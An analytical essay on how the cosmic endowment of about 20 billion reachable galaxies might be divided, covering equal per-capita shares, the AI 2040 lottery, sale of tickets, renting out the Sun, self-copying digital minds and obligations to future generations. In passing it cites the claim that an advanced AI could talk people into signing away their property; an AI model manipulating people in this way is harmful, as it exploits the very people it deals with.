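# Who should own the reachable universe? Rules for dividing cosmic resources among people and groups

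## What there is to divide and what a rule must decide

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It may include about 20 billion galaxies, none of which currently belongs to anyone. For most of history this lack of ownership hasn't mattered, because nobody could get there. Advanced AI may change this, because machines that can do engineering and build copies of themselves could make settling other galaxies practical far sooner than human labour would. People will then need an entitlement rule, which sets out who has a rightful claim to which part of the endowment, and why.

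In August 2026 the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner spoke of saving money to buy entire galaxies, as Landymore reported in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (2026). A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, had published *AI 2040*, a scenario whose epilogue divides up the galaxies. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept that material out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find it too weird. Landymore objected that Aschenbrenner had ignored the speed of light, and that limit is the right place to start.

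### Why the endowment has a limit

Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group, so those stay within reach. Everything further out is receding as space expands. Because this expansion is speeding up and nothing travels faster than light, a traveller can never reach most galaxies. If the expansion were steady or slowing down, a traveller could eventually reach any of them.

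The argument takes one integral. Let *a*(*t*) be the scale factor, the distance between two far-apart galaxies at time *t* divided by their distance today. A light ray crosses one light-year of space each year, but on a map drawn to today's scale that step has a length of only 1/*a*(*t*) light-years. The furthest the ray can ever get on the map is therefore

*r* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), with *t* running from today to infinity.

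As a rough check, suppose that all large distances double every 12 billion years, the rate that expansion approaches in the standard cosmological model. The ray covers about 8.7 billion light-years of the map during the first doubling, half as much during the second, half of that during the third, and so on for ever, for a total of about 17.3 billion light-years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) does the full calculation with measured values and gets 16.5 billion.

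Ord calls everything inside that radius the affectable universe, and cosmologists call its boundary the event horizon. According to the chapter on the expanding universe in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. Astronomers see the light these galaxies emitted long ago and will never see them as they are today. Ord uses a recent estimate of the density of galaxies to calculate that about 17.5 billion remain inside the horizon, and rounds this to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. These galaxies hold between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and make up less than 5% of the galaxies now in view. About 98% of the matter in the region is of doubtful use, because it is either dark matter or gas that may be spread too thinly between the galaxies for anyone ever to gather.

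All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If dark energy were somewhat weaker, little would change as long as the expansion kept accelerating. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, though Ord suspects that most of the distant matter would decay before anyone reached it.

The endowment is also shrinking by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of the total. Even a million years' delay would lose only one part in five thousand, so the shrinkage leaves ample time to argue about ownership. Any real need to hurry would have to come from rivalry between claimants.

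### How much there is for each person

Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among 8.2 billion people would give each person about 2.4 galaxies, or between 120 billion and 12 trillion stars. Ord's unrounded count gives 2.1 galaxies each, but the larger uncertainty is how fast anyone can travel. The volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so spacecraft that average a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed.

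*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates the reach of probes launched at three speeds. The last column of the table divides each total by 8.2 billion.

| Speed | Galaxies in reach | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 0.014, or one for 71 people |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 0.09, or one for 11 people |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 0.5, or one for two people |
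| Light speed (Ord's upper bound) | 20 billion | 2.4 |

The first three rows are low estimates because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast all the way, losing speed as space expands. Ord allows for craft that stop and accelerate again. A craft that maintained half of light speed this way could reach an eighth of the affectable universe, or 2.5 billion galaxies, about twenty times the number in the first row. "A couple of galaxies each" is therefore close to the maximum, and it is quite possible that each share would be a small fraction of one galaxy.

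Galaxies are an awkward unit of division in any case. They vary enormously in size and in how soon their owners could use them. Even at the speed of light, reaching the nearer half would take 30 billion years. It would also be hard to hand over four-tenths of a galaxy. *AI 2040* gives out equal shares by lottery, and a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's page on the Alignment Forum, estimates that each ticket is worth a ten-billionth of the reachable universe in expectation.

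Armstrong and Sandberg also imagine machines that dismantle Mercury in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The collectors then power the launch of probes to every galaxy in reach, each carrying a 30-gram device that copies itself on arrival. The launches use at most six hours of the sun's output. With a 500-tonne device, they take between 750 and 11,400 years, which is still a short time on a cosmic scale. The plan needs technology that does not exist, and Armstrong and Sandberg gave humanity a few millennia to develop the self-replicating machines and the AI. But if they are even roughly right, a single government or company that controlled the sun's energy could send probes to the whole endowment before anyone else sent one.

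### What a larger share would buy

A person needs very little of a galaxy to be comfortable. In *AI 2040*, the state pays every citizen a yearly dividend that reaches $1.6 million by 2035, before anyone divides the stars. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander makes light of the worry about shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander argues that the worst outcome for a poor person under a future oligarchy is owning "a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

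*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this doesn't settle the matter, because resources can provide more than comfort. A mansion's owner soon stops caring about more floor space but may keep caring about more years of life. A mind that runs on computers lives for as long as it has usable energy, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of it as one galaxy. On this view, someone who holds one galaxy has the same luxuries as someone who holds a thousand, but lives about a thousandth as long.

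The number of lives a share can support scales in the same way. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's assumption that an average star system could support a billion lives per century, a figure Bostrom meant to be very conservative. At that rate, an equal share of 120 billion stars would support about 10²⁰ lives every century, and half a share would support half as many. Who holds the other half therefore matters to anyone who cares how many people live or what their lives are like.

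Cosmic resources can also be used for projects. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia", a society like the present one but without its worst faults and with plenty of whatever people now want. He argues that this world might still fall far short of the best one within reach, and that the gap between them might be much larger than the gap between today's world and the utopia. Whoever owns the galaxies would decide how much effort goes into closing that larger gap.

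The crux is whether the good that resources do levels off as someone gets more of them. It surely does for one person's comfort, but hardly at all for the number of lives the resources can support. Personal lifespan is the doubtful case. The owner of one galaxy could already live unimaginably long, and it is far from obvious that living a thousand times longer would be a thousand times better for that person. A reader replying to the LessWrong essay raises a worry that applies either way, which is that property is power, and people with much more of it use it to take from people with less. Relative shares could then matter even to someone who wants only enough to live comfortably.

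### Five choices and five rules

Whoever writes an entitlement rule has to settle five things, and leaving one of them out usually settles it by accident.

1. Who counts. The candidates run from adults now alive to children not yet born, and on to digital minds, which someone could copy by the million.
2. Who holds the share. It could be each person, a nation on behalf of its citizens, or a value community, a group defined by what its members want the future to be like.
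3. From what date. A division can happen once, or it can come in stages. The LessWrong essay would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of space to some later contest or civic process.
4. Whether the holder may sell. The same essay argues for inalienable shares, which a holder may use but may not sell, pledge or give away. Where sale is free, an equal start can drift towards whatever distribution of wealth the buyers brought with them.
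5. What grounds the claim. A claimant might point to being a person, to having arrived first, to having helped to make the settlement possible, or to a promise that somebody gave.

The five rules compared here come from different answers to these questions. Equal per-capita shares give every person who counts an equal share, and with an open list the shares are recalculated as later persons join. A closed list, or population snapshot, gives equal shares only to people alive on one fixed date. First possession gives an unowned thing to whoever first takes or uses it. Some versions add the Lockean proviso, John Locke's condition that the taker leave "enough, and as good" for others. Reward for building AI gives the largest shares to those whose work or money produced the technology. (A cruder, related rule would divide the stars in proportion to present wealth, at about 4.4 million stars per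 dollar according to the calculation in *If the stars were given out today*.) Under the last rule, AI companies pledge in advance to share their windfall, meaning profits so large that they form a noticeable part of the world economy. The company remains the first owner, and everybody else gets a claim against it.

### Tests of fairness and feasibility

Equal regard for persons is the plainest test of fairness. Nobody's claim should be smaller because of poverty, nationality or birth.

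Effort and risk ought to count too. An engineer who spends ten years making AI safe has done more towards the settlement of space than a bystander has, and an investor may have lost a fortune trying to contribute. But the AI Futures Project holds that the race between AI companies could easily kill everyone, and if that is right, bystanders have also been bearing a risk, without being asked. A rule that rewards investors for risking their money needs some justification if it gives the public nothing for the risk to their lives.

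People born after the division pose a harder problem. They will have had no chance to stake a claim or join a list, and over billions of years they will vastly outnumber everyone alive today. A fair rule has to leave them something, or its supporters have to explain why it doesn't have to.

The remaining test of fairness is waste, which leaves less for everybody. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a free-for-all in which settlers burn up stars to push their probes closer to the speed of light, because whoever arrives first keeps what is there. Forethought admits that nobody knows how large the loss would be, or whether a star's energy can be harvested that quickly. In the worst case, the race could consume much of what the settlers were competing for.

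A rule can pass all of these and still never take effect, because it must also be acceptable to the controllers of AI, meaning the companies, governments or people able to direct the most capable systems. The AI Futures Project warns that even if the companies make their systems obedient, a very small group, possibly one person, could command the world's only superintelligences for some months. During those months, nobody would enforce a rule that this group rejected.

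A rule could also fail because it is too hard to administer. Somebody has to keep the list of shareholders, tell one claimant from another, and judge whether two galaxies are worth the same. Readers of the LessWrong essay quickly pointed out that if new persons qualify for shares, people have a reason to clone themselves.

The last consideration is stability, or whether the division would hold once people had made it. Several writers doubt that it could. *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to think that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence, and *Dos Capital* extends the doubt to property on Earth. Both dispute the forecast that today's shares and deeds will carry over into space. A rule designed for dividing space might hold up better, but it would still have to cope with distance. Forethought points out that if one settler seized another's galaxy,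 the neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and would then have little reason to go and fight. Its remedy is to put a superintelligent guard on every departing probe, strong enough to overrule the colony and bound to a short code that includes respect for property. Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only that code.

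## The AI 2040 proposal for equal shares by lottery

The AI Futures Project would give everyone the same set of lottery tickets for the stars. The proposal appears in the epilogue of *AI 2040* and in a supplement called the Space Governance Plan, which the team lists under "Speculative Analysis". Like the rest of the scenario, it is a recommendation, not a prediction. By the time the lottery takes place, the United States and China have agreed to slow down, and dozens of companies have caught up with the leading AI developers. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, and delegates with AI advisers then negotiate a treaty on space. The plan therefore assumes that the hardest step for any entitlement rule, getting those who control AI to accept it, is largely over.

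### From tickets to galaxies

Opper, a website where AI models debate one another, presented six models with a restatement of the scheme. In this version, planners divide everything beyond the solar system into parcels whose size grows with the cube of their distance from Earth, from single stars nearby to whole galaxies far away. Each person gets a one-in-ten-billion chance of winning each parcel and can sell their tickets before the draw. Winners can do almost anything with their property, including sell it, as long as they respect a Universal Bill of Rights.

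Under a strictly cubic rule, a parcel twice as far away is eight times as large. The volume of space also grows eightfold each time the distance doubles, so there are as many parcels between one and two billion light-years away as between two and four billion. The larger parcels presumably make up for the longer wait to reach them. Most of what a person could win is very far away, because seven-eighths of the affectable universe's volume lies in the outer half of its radius.

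To see what the draw would do, suppose that each of the 20 billion galaxies is one parcel and goes at random to one of 10 billion people. The average person wins two. The chance of missing any given galaxy is 1 − 1/10¹⁰, so the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − 1/10¹⁰)^(2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

With an average of two galaxies per person, about 1.35 billion people would win none. The chance of winning exactly *k* galaxies when the average is *m* is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!, the Poisson distribution. By this formula, 27% of people would win one galaxy, another 27% would win two, and 5% would win five or more. The luckiest person would win about 16.

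Slower spacecraft would make the results far more unequal. The lower three rows of the table use the reach that Armstrong and Sandberg calculated for coasting probes.

| Speed | Galaxies in reach | Average per person | People who win none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 20 billion | 2 | 13.5% |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | 0.41 | 66% |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 0.08 | 93% |
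| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Almost everyone who missed out on a galaxy would still win stars, because the stars of the Milky Way are separate parcels. If there are 100 billion of them, the average person would win ten, and only about 450,000 people worldwide would win none. But someone with ten stars and no galaxy would own only a ten-billionth as much as the winner of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way.

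So the plan gives people equal chances but unequal results. A lottery is a natural way to award something that nobody can split, such as a donated kidney, whereas a galaxy's owners could divide it star by star. Smaller parcels would make people's shares more equal but harder to use. If the lottery awarded every star in the reachable universe separately, each person would win about 200 billion, and two people's totals would typically differ by a few parts in a million. However, each person's stars would be spread across all 20 billion galaxies, about ten to a galaxy, and nobody could govern or even visit such an estate.

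People could avoid much of this by pooling their tickets. A hundred people who agree to share their winnings can expect 200 galaxies, give or take about 14 (the square root of 200), so each member nearly always gets between 1.7 and 2.3. If everyone on Earth joined one pool, the draw would not affect anyone's share. If expansion were limited to half the speed of light, though, a pool of a hundred could expect little more than one galaxy and would have a 31% chance of winning none, so pools would need thousands of members to be safe.

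In Opper's debate, four of the six models favoured pooling, partly because random winnings would lie too far apart to be much use. Members of a pool can be more certain of what they will get, but they give up sole control because they have to agree on how to use it. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what a person wants galaxies for. For someone who wants to support as many lives as possible, two galaxies for sure are about as good as an even chance of four or none. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable and very long life gets much more from the first galaxy than from the fourth, and so has good reason to join a pool.

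### What owners may do

The bill of rights would forbid slavery and torture, but the team says in the supplement that advanced AI may need "non-trivial reflection" to work out exactly what those words cover. One open question is which experiences are bad for the being that has them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why, if the AI advisers can settle such questions, the delegates don't ask them to work out the rest of moral philosophy before dividing anything.

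One member of the team largely agreed, replying that people in that position should mostly hand such problems to the AI systems, and that the epilogue spells out a division to show concretely what a solution might look like. The lottery is therefore more an example than a settled policy. The team member also conceded that making AI philosophically competent could be very hard, and that the team should have thought about this more carefully.

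The proposal is simple, which is an advantage. Another participant in the discussion wanted a plan that a reasonably smart person could read in one paragraph and recognise as fair. Commenters kept raising an alternative called coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should act on what people would want after thinking for much longer. Nobody in the thread could explain it in a paragraph that satisfied the others. One participant also worried that a person who had thought for a thousand years might want things they would find alien today.

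Another objection, from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's page, was that the plan would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, who could obey every rule against slavery and torture and still waste most of what a galaxy could offer. Defenders of the plan answered that the likely alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values prevail, and that mutual tolerance had worked better than religious wars. They also expected strict beliefs to change within a few thousand years.

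I find no good support for that last expectation in a world with obedient AI.

A believer could instruct an AI system to keep them faithful forever, and others might do the same to prove their loyalty. One defender suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. Someone would also have to enforce all these limits at a great distance. Forethought developed its scheme for AI guards from a passing remark in the supplement.

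### Delays, stages and a prize for altruism

The team suggests three changes to the basic lottery. The mildest is a waiting period before anyone may sell, which the team calls somewhat paternalistic. It would give people time to learn what a galaxy is worth, but once it ended they could sell as freely as under the basic lottery.

Another option is to release the endowment in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. People born after the first draw could then take part in later ones, and people could correct the mistakes of one round in the next. The waits can't keep growing tenfold, however, because the tenth release would come after ten billion years. By then, on the rough assumption that distances double every 12 billion years, more than four-fifths of the endowment would be out of reach from Earth. Humanity would therefore have to send probes early and decide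 later who owned what they found.

The last idea is to give 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. This would shrink ordinary shares only slightly, from an average of 2 galaxies to 1.8, and raise the proportion of people who win none from 13.5% to 16.5%. But if a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 galaxies, so people would have a strong incentive to fake altruism or influence the judges. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander appeals to reputation instead. He asks readers whether they want distant descendants to remember them for helping at a crucial moment or for ending up with a slightly bigger moon. This incentive uses up no galaxies, but it only works on people who care what the far future thinks of them.

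### The case against free trade in tickets

Free trade is attractive because it lets both sides get something they prefer. Someone who wants to live an ordinary life on Earth may have no use for a galaxy ten billion light-years away, while someone else would gladly give up a house for it.

The LessWrong essay against permanent inequality objects that such trades would carry the distribution of wealth at the moment AI arrives over into the ownership of space, because the wealthy can offer things that people want now in exchange for tickets. The team concedes this in the epilogue but considers it tolerable, because even the poorest would be rich by today's standards. The essay replies that rich countries still have poor people who die for lack of money, from rationed medicine, homelessness or untreated illness, and it expects a milder version of this in the future. It also predicts that politicians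 who hear "a permanent underclass is fine as long as everyone is rich" will soon forget the condition that everyone be rich.

The most practical argument for equal tickets is that they give people less reason to compete for wealth before the draw, since everyone gets a share whatever they do. If money will buy galaxies, people have a reason to grab as much of it as they can beforehand, by taking reckless bets and by fighting safety measures that might delay the payoff. The team similarly warns in the supplement that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for position. Allowing free sale restores some of this motive, because money can then buy galaxies.

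The essay's first remedy is to make shares inalienable, which would rule out even thousand-year leases. American law already has rules of this kind. People can't sell their organs or sign away their Social Security benefits, and some trusts stop beneficiaries from handing over their future payments. The essay contrasts these with the vouchers that Russians received after the fall of the Soviet Union and mostly sold cheaply. *On owning galaxies* argues that an advanced AI that respected contracts to the letter could still talk people into signing everything away. It makes this point to argue against trusting property rights at all, but the point is also a reason to ban transfers.

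But a ban would fit badly with a lottery. The 1.35 billion people who won no galaxy could never buy one, and a ban that covered tickets would also stop people from pooling them. Winners couldn't exchange distant parcels for neighbouring ones. A narrower rule could allow pools and swaps of parcels, and forbid only sales for money or other assets on Earth. That would block the trade the essay objects to, but it would need some policing, because buyers would look for ways to pay secretly. The alternative is to drop the lottery and give everyone an equal stake in a common pool from the start.

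The second remedy is to hand out space in rounds, one shell 1,000 light-years thick at a time. The author offers this as a first idea after a few minutes' thought, and the numbers would need work. The first round would contain about ten million stars, or one for every thousand people. Beyond the Milky Way, most shells would be nearly empty until they reached another galaxy. The shell boundaries would then cut through that galaxy, because a large galaxy is about a hundred times as wide as a shell is thick. Rounds that released equal numbers of galaxies would work better. The harder problem is that winners of early rounds could use their resources to win later ones, and the author accepts that the rules would have to correct for this.

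### What a galaxy would cost

How many lottery tickets the wealthy could buy up depends on the price. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's page doubts they could buy many. The commenter argues that giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would flood the market with new capital, and that there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. The commenter also expects some holders to keep their tickets for odd reasons, such as hoping that new life on their worlds would worship them.

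Other writers on LessWrong have tried to estimate the price of a galaxy. Their upper limit is $25,000, which assumes that all 20 billion galaxies together are worth as much as everything people now own, about $500 trillion. Their lower limit is $250, or 1% of the upper limit. Both figures are amounts that the buyer would invest in the stock market today and spend when the sale takes place.

At the upper limit, the commenter is right. Half the galaxies would cost half of the world's wealth. According to *If the stars were given out today*, the richest 1.5% of people hold 47.5% of that wealth, so they couldn't quite afford half the galaxies even if they sold everything else they owned. At the lower limit, half the galaxies would cost $2.5 trillion. By the same paper's figures, the 26 people worth more than $50 billion each have about $2.7 trillion in total. They could buy half of the reachable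 universe if their buying didn't raise the price, but it surely would.

The argument for the lower limit is also weak. The reasoning is that if galaxies sold for less than $250, some later government would declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes. That is a reason to think a very cheap sale wouldn't last, but it wouldn't keep the price above $250, because buyers who expect to lose their purchase will offer less.

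Conditions in the scenario point towards a higher price. Russians sold their vouchers in hard times, whereas citizens in *AI 2040* already live comfortably on the state's dividend and don't need to sell. However, the estimate assumes that most people can invest in assets that grow as fast as the economy. *Dos Capital* examines a forecast by Patel and Trammell in which most people cannot. In that forecast, robots replace workers, nearly all income goes to the robots' owners, and the most patient investors end up with the galaxies.

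Even a high price wouldn't fully answer the essay's objection, because the rich could create a vast gap by buying a minority of the tickets. Suppose only one person in ten sells, which puts two billion galaxies on the market. The world's roughly 2,700 billionaires own about $14 trillion, enough to buy them all at up to $7,000 each. They would then hold about 750,000 galaxies apiece, while people who kept their tickets would have two on average. The sellers' descendants would inherit the results of a choice they had no part in.

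### Renting out the Sun

*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a sketch from early 2026, proposes that each person own one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output, without the draw or the sale. Each share would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, or some two thousand times the power all of humanity uses today. Anyone could collect sunlight up to their share for free. A company that collected more would have to rent the difference from other people.

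Owners would set their prices in a central database, and the state would match each company with the cheapest unrented slice. The company might get a $283 bill, due within 30 days, and the money would go to the slice's owner. Cheating would be difficult because large solar farms are hard to hide. Everyone's share would be the same size and equally useful, and owners could rent out their shares temporarily without losing them.

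AI 2040 raises the concern that rents would slow down the first companies to collect solar energy in space, at a stage when any progress would benefit everyone. The matching rule should reduce this problem. While companies use only 1% of the sunlight, owners of the other 99% compete for tenants, so the rent should fall close to zero. For the same reason, the scheme would pay people very little until sunlight became scarce. Another risk is that an energy company could demand cheap sunlight from job applicants if owners were allowed to choose their tenants. A person who could copy their own mind might also multiply their claims.

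A reader of the post suggested that people commit their slices directly to projects, such as a colony at Alpha Centauri or making Mars habitable, instead of collecting rent. One slice is far more energy than a person could reasonably use, and large projects need a great deal of energy. Committing slices would work like voting on which projects get sunlight, but people would give up some of the flexibility of a market, in which projects pay for the energy they use and owners spend the money as they like.

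Rent also needs a government that can collect it, and distance limits where that could work. Light leaving now can cover at most 16.5 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, and that limit has to include both a message to a galaxy and the payment coming back. Earth could therefore collect rent only from galaxies within half that distance, which make up an eighth of the reachable total, or about 2.5 billion.

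## Equal shares when minds can be copied

Dividing anything equally requires counting the people who will share it. The number of claimants has always grown slowly, because a new adult takes about twenty years to raise. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would change if computers could run minds with experiences, wishes and moral claims. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind exactly, and the copy would start out as an adult, able to work, vote and make more copies. Shulman and Bostrom discuss welfare payments and elections, but equal ownership of the galaxies would also be vulnerable to copying if new claimants could join.

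### How one mind could take over an open list

Suppose that 8 billion people share 20 billion galaxies on an open list, so that each holds 2.5. One of these people is a digital mind that copies itself. Shulman and Bostrom appeal to two principles of non-discrimination, which hold that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever material they run on and however they came into existence. By that standard, the copy is also a person and joins the list.

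The copy's share comes almost entirely from strangers. The original alone held one part in 8 billion of the endowment. Together the pair hold nearly twice that, while everyone else's share shrinks by an amount too small to notice. Both minds can then copy themselves, and so can the four that result. After *k* doublings the lineage has 2ᵏ members. If the *N* people outside it don't multiply, the lineage's fraction of the endowment is

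2ᵏ / (*N* + 2ᵏ).

| Doublings | Members of the lineage | Lineage's part of the endowment | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00001% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12% | 2.2 |
| 33 | 8.59 billion | 52% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 99.3% | 0.018 |

If every mind gets an equal share, and one mind and its copies keep doubling in number, their combined share is still tiny after 20 doublings. After 33, they outnumber the other 8 billion people and own more than half of everything. At one doubling a day, that would take less than five weeks.

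Lack of energy wouldn't prevent the copying if computers became as efficient as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. After 71 doublings, there would be so many shareholders that each would get less than one star, even with 100 billion stars in every galaxy. Yet running all those minds would take only about a hundredth of 1% of the sun's output. An ordinary shareholder's share could become worthless before the first probe left the solar system.

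A mind may have reason to copy itself even though its own share shrinks along with everyone else's, because a fresh copy has the same memories and aims and will probably use its galaxies for the same things. *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) describes a being with an even better reason. It splits into a million individuals, claims a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merges back into one very well-off individual.

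A lineage that copies itself slowly will still see its share shrink if another copies itself faster. If one lineage doubles every month and another every two months, the faster one is 64 times as large after a year and a billion times as large after five. Even minds that would prefer to stay single would have a reason to multiply, to protect their share. Once copies are a majority of minds, they are also a majority of voters, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then give them control of the property system itself. Any repair to the list therefore has to be in place, and protected from repeal, before the copying starts.

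### Three ways to repair the list

The simplest fix is a closed list. If *E* is the size of the endowment and *N* is the number of people on the list, each of them gets *E*/*N*. Anyone who comes later, including a new copy, gets nothing, so nobody gains galaxies by making copies. The basic *AI 2040* lottery works this way for ten billion people, and Alaska and Russia have both used closed lists on a smaller scale.

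But even if the list is closed, copying makes it hard to identify the people on it. In *New in Draft* (2026), an excerpt from a paper on unhumanlike AI, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person called Shriya who duplicates herself. Both Shriyas remember the original's whole life, so both would remember signing up for a share. Schwitzgebel thinks the second Shriya should probably get half of the first's money, although the second is, strictly speaking, a newborn.

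That suggests a lineage share, which passes from a founder to the founder's descendants and splits as they multiply. After *k* doublings, each member of the line holds *E*/(*N* × 2ᵏ), and the line still holds *E*/*N*. Shulman and Bostrom mention the same device for elections, where someone who makes duplicates might have to share one vote with them. Each parent must divide only what that parent holds. If all living descendants of a founder shared equally, cousins could still take galaxies from one another by copying faster.

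The remaining fix lets new minds claim shares but limits reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that humans could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Any society with a welfare system would then ration births or make parents set aside enough money in advance to support each child. They argue that if people would accept those rules for themselves, they can fairly apply them to digital minds.

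Protecting equal shares requires a ceiling on the number of persons, not just a limit on how fast they can be copied. With a ceiling of *M*, nobody's share falls below *E*/*M*. Schwitzgebel considers allowing each AI person one copy a year, and notes that the population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. Under steady growth at a rate *g*, each share after *t* years is *E*/(*N*(1 + *g*)ᵗ). Even at 1% a year, shares would halve in 70 years and fall to a thousandth of their original size in about 700. Making copies wait before they qualify for a share only postpones the problem.

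The alternative is to require whoever makes a new person to give that person a full share of *E*/*N* from their own resources, while everyone else keeps what they have.

The table compares the outcomes in galaxies, starting from 2.5 each. The founder is a digital mind whose line has doubled ten times, to 1,024 members. The late-born child is the only child of two human parents with one share each. The ceiling is 16 billion persons, and the list is full.

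| Rule | Founder | Late-born child | Copy after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lineage shares | 0.0024 | 1.7 | 0.0024 |
| Open list with a ceiling | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25, if it has a permit |
| Open list with a charge to the parent | 0, unless it buys more | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Lineage shares deal best with the race to copy, because splitting and merging leave a line's total unchanged and nobody outside the line loses anything. They also need no limit on births. But they make inequality hereditary. A copy in the example isn't poor, with about 240 million stars, but it has a thousandth of what its neighbours have because of decisions its ancestors made. And an AI system that isn't a copy of anybody on the list has no founder to inherit from.

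The charge treats newcomers much better, but only the wealthy could afford to have descendants. To bring its line to 1,024 members with full shares, the founder would have to buy 1,023 more shares, or about 2,560 galaxies. At an estimated $250 to $25,000 per galaxy, that would cost between $640,000 and $64 million. If shares were inalienable in every respect, the founder couldn't even give its own share to a copy. An exception for gifts to one's own offspring would allow one copy but leave the founder with no share. The charge also implicitly caps the population, because there are only 8 billion full shares.

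### The claims of people not yet born

A closed list leaves late-born people dependent on gifts, usually from their parents. An open list gives them a share by right, but it lets one parent's choices shrink everyone else's share. Philosophers have debated this conflict for ordinary children. The most useful treatment for dividing the stars is Steiner and Vallentyne's *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (2009). They are left-libertarians, who hold that people fully own themselves but that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. They read the Lockean proviso strictly, so anyone who takes resources must leave an equally valuable share for each other person.

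In one example, ten people hold resources worth 90 units, or 9 each. Twenty more people then arrive, though nobody chose to bring them. Everyone is now entitled to 3 units, so each of the original ten has to give up 6 units or pay compensation. In general, if *n* people hold resources with a total value of *V* and *m* more people arrive, each person is entitled to *V*/(*n* + *m*). The list of claimants stays open, so shares shrink again if more people arrive later.

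Steiner and Vallentyne give a different answer when somebody has chosen to create the newcomer. Suppose two people hold 30 units each, and one of them deliberately creates a third person. An open list would give all three 20. Steiner and Vallentyne would give the child the parent's 30 units, leaving the parent with nothing and the neighbour with 30. They argue that people have a right to an equal initial share, not to a fresh division whenever circumstances change. Someone who burned 20 of their 30 units couldn't ask the neighbour to split what remained, and Steiner and Vallentyne think the same applies to someone who uses up a share by having a child.

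Eric Rakowski defends a version of this view, as do Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, who named it Parental Provision. Casal and Williams add that parents may have to compensate people whom their children leave worse off, even though justice need not require a subsidy for parents whose children leave others better off. Vallentyne's earlier paper, *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (2002), asked less of parents on the child's behalf. It held that their only special duty to the child was to make sure its life would be worth living, and that they owed it to other people to ensure the child didn't reduce what equality entitled those people to. A life worth living takes far less than 2.5 galaxies, so on that earlier view a founder could create a great many contented copies with no galaxies of their own.

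Copying fits Parental Provision better than most human births do. Steiner and Vallentyne limit their argument to parents who have children intentionally and get what they expected, and a mind that orders a thousand copies of itself meets both conditions. But under their rule, if the parent can't provide the child's share, everyone else has to, because the child's right to it doesn't depend on what the parent has. A founder who had already given everything away could make a million more copies, and strangers would have to provide a share for each one. The parent must therefore provide the share before the copy exists, as under the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

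How much people alive today can claim depends heavily on whether later generations count as new arrivals with claims of their own or as the result of their parents' choices. At Bostrom's rate of a billion lives per star system per century, today's 8 billion people would be entitled to about eight stars in total if they had to share equally with everyone who lived during the first century of full settlement. If parents are instead responsible for providing for their own children, today's people can take the entire endowment and pass it down.

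One defence of a closed list, which Steiner and Vallentyne take seriously, is that people who don't exist can't have rights. Libertarians have usually held that rights protect the ability to choose, and future people can't choose anything yet. Steiner and Vallentyne admit that this view has trouble with the case of someone who sets a bomb today to kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow. The defence also gives little help to an owner who lives for a very long time. Once the newcomers exist, they can make choices, and on every theory of rights that Steiner and Vallentyne consider, they can then demand their share from owners who are still alive.

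Limits on inheritance could give later people a share even if the original list of owners is closed. On Steiner and Vallentyne's view, the dead have no right to leave property to anyone, so whatever a person owns at death returns to the common pool, where later people could claim it. That would work well for mortals, but minds that live for billions of years would return almost nothing, and owners who expected to die could give their galaxies away beforehand. Steiner and Vallentyne don't settle whether justice allows a tax on such gifts. The answer depends on whether equality covers only natural resources or also what people have made and given to one another.

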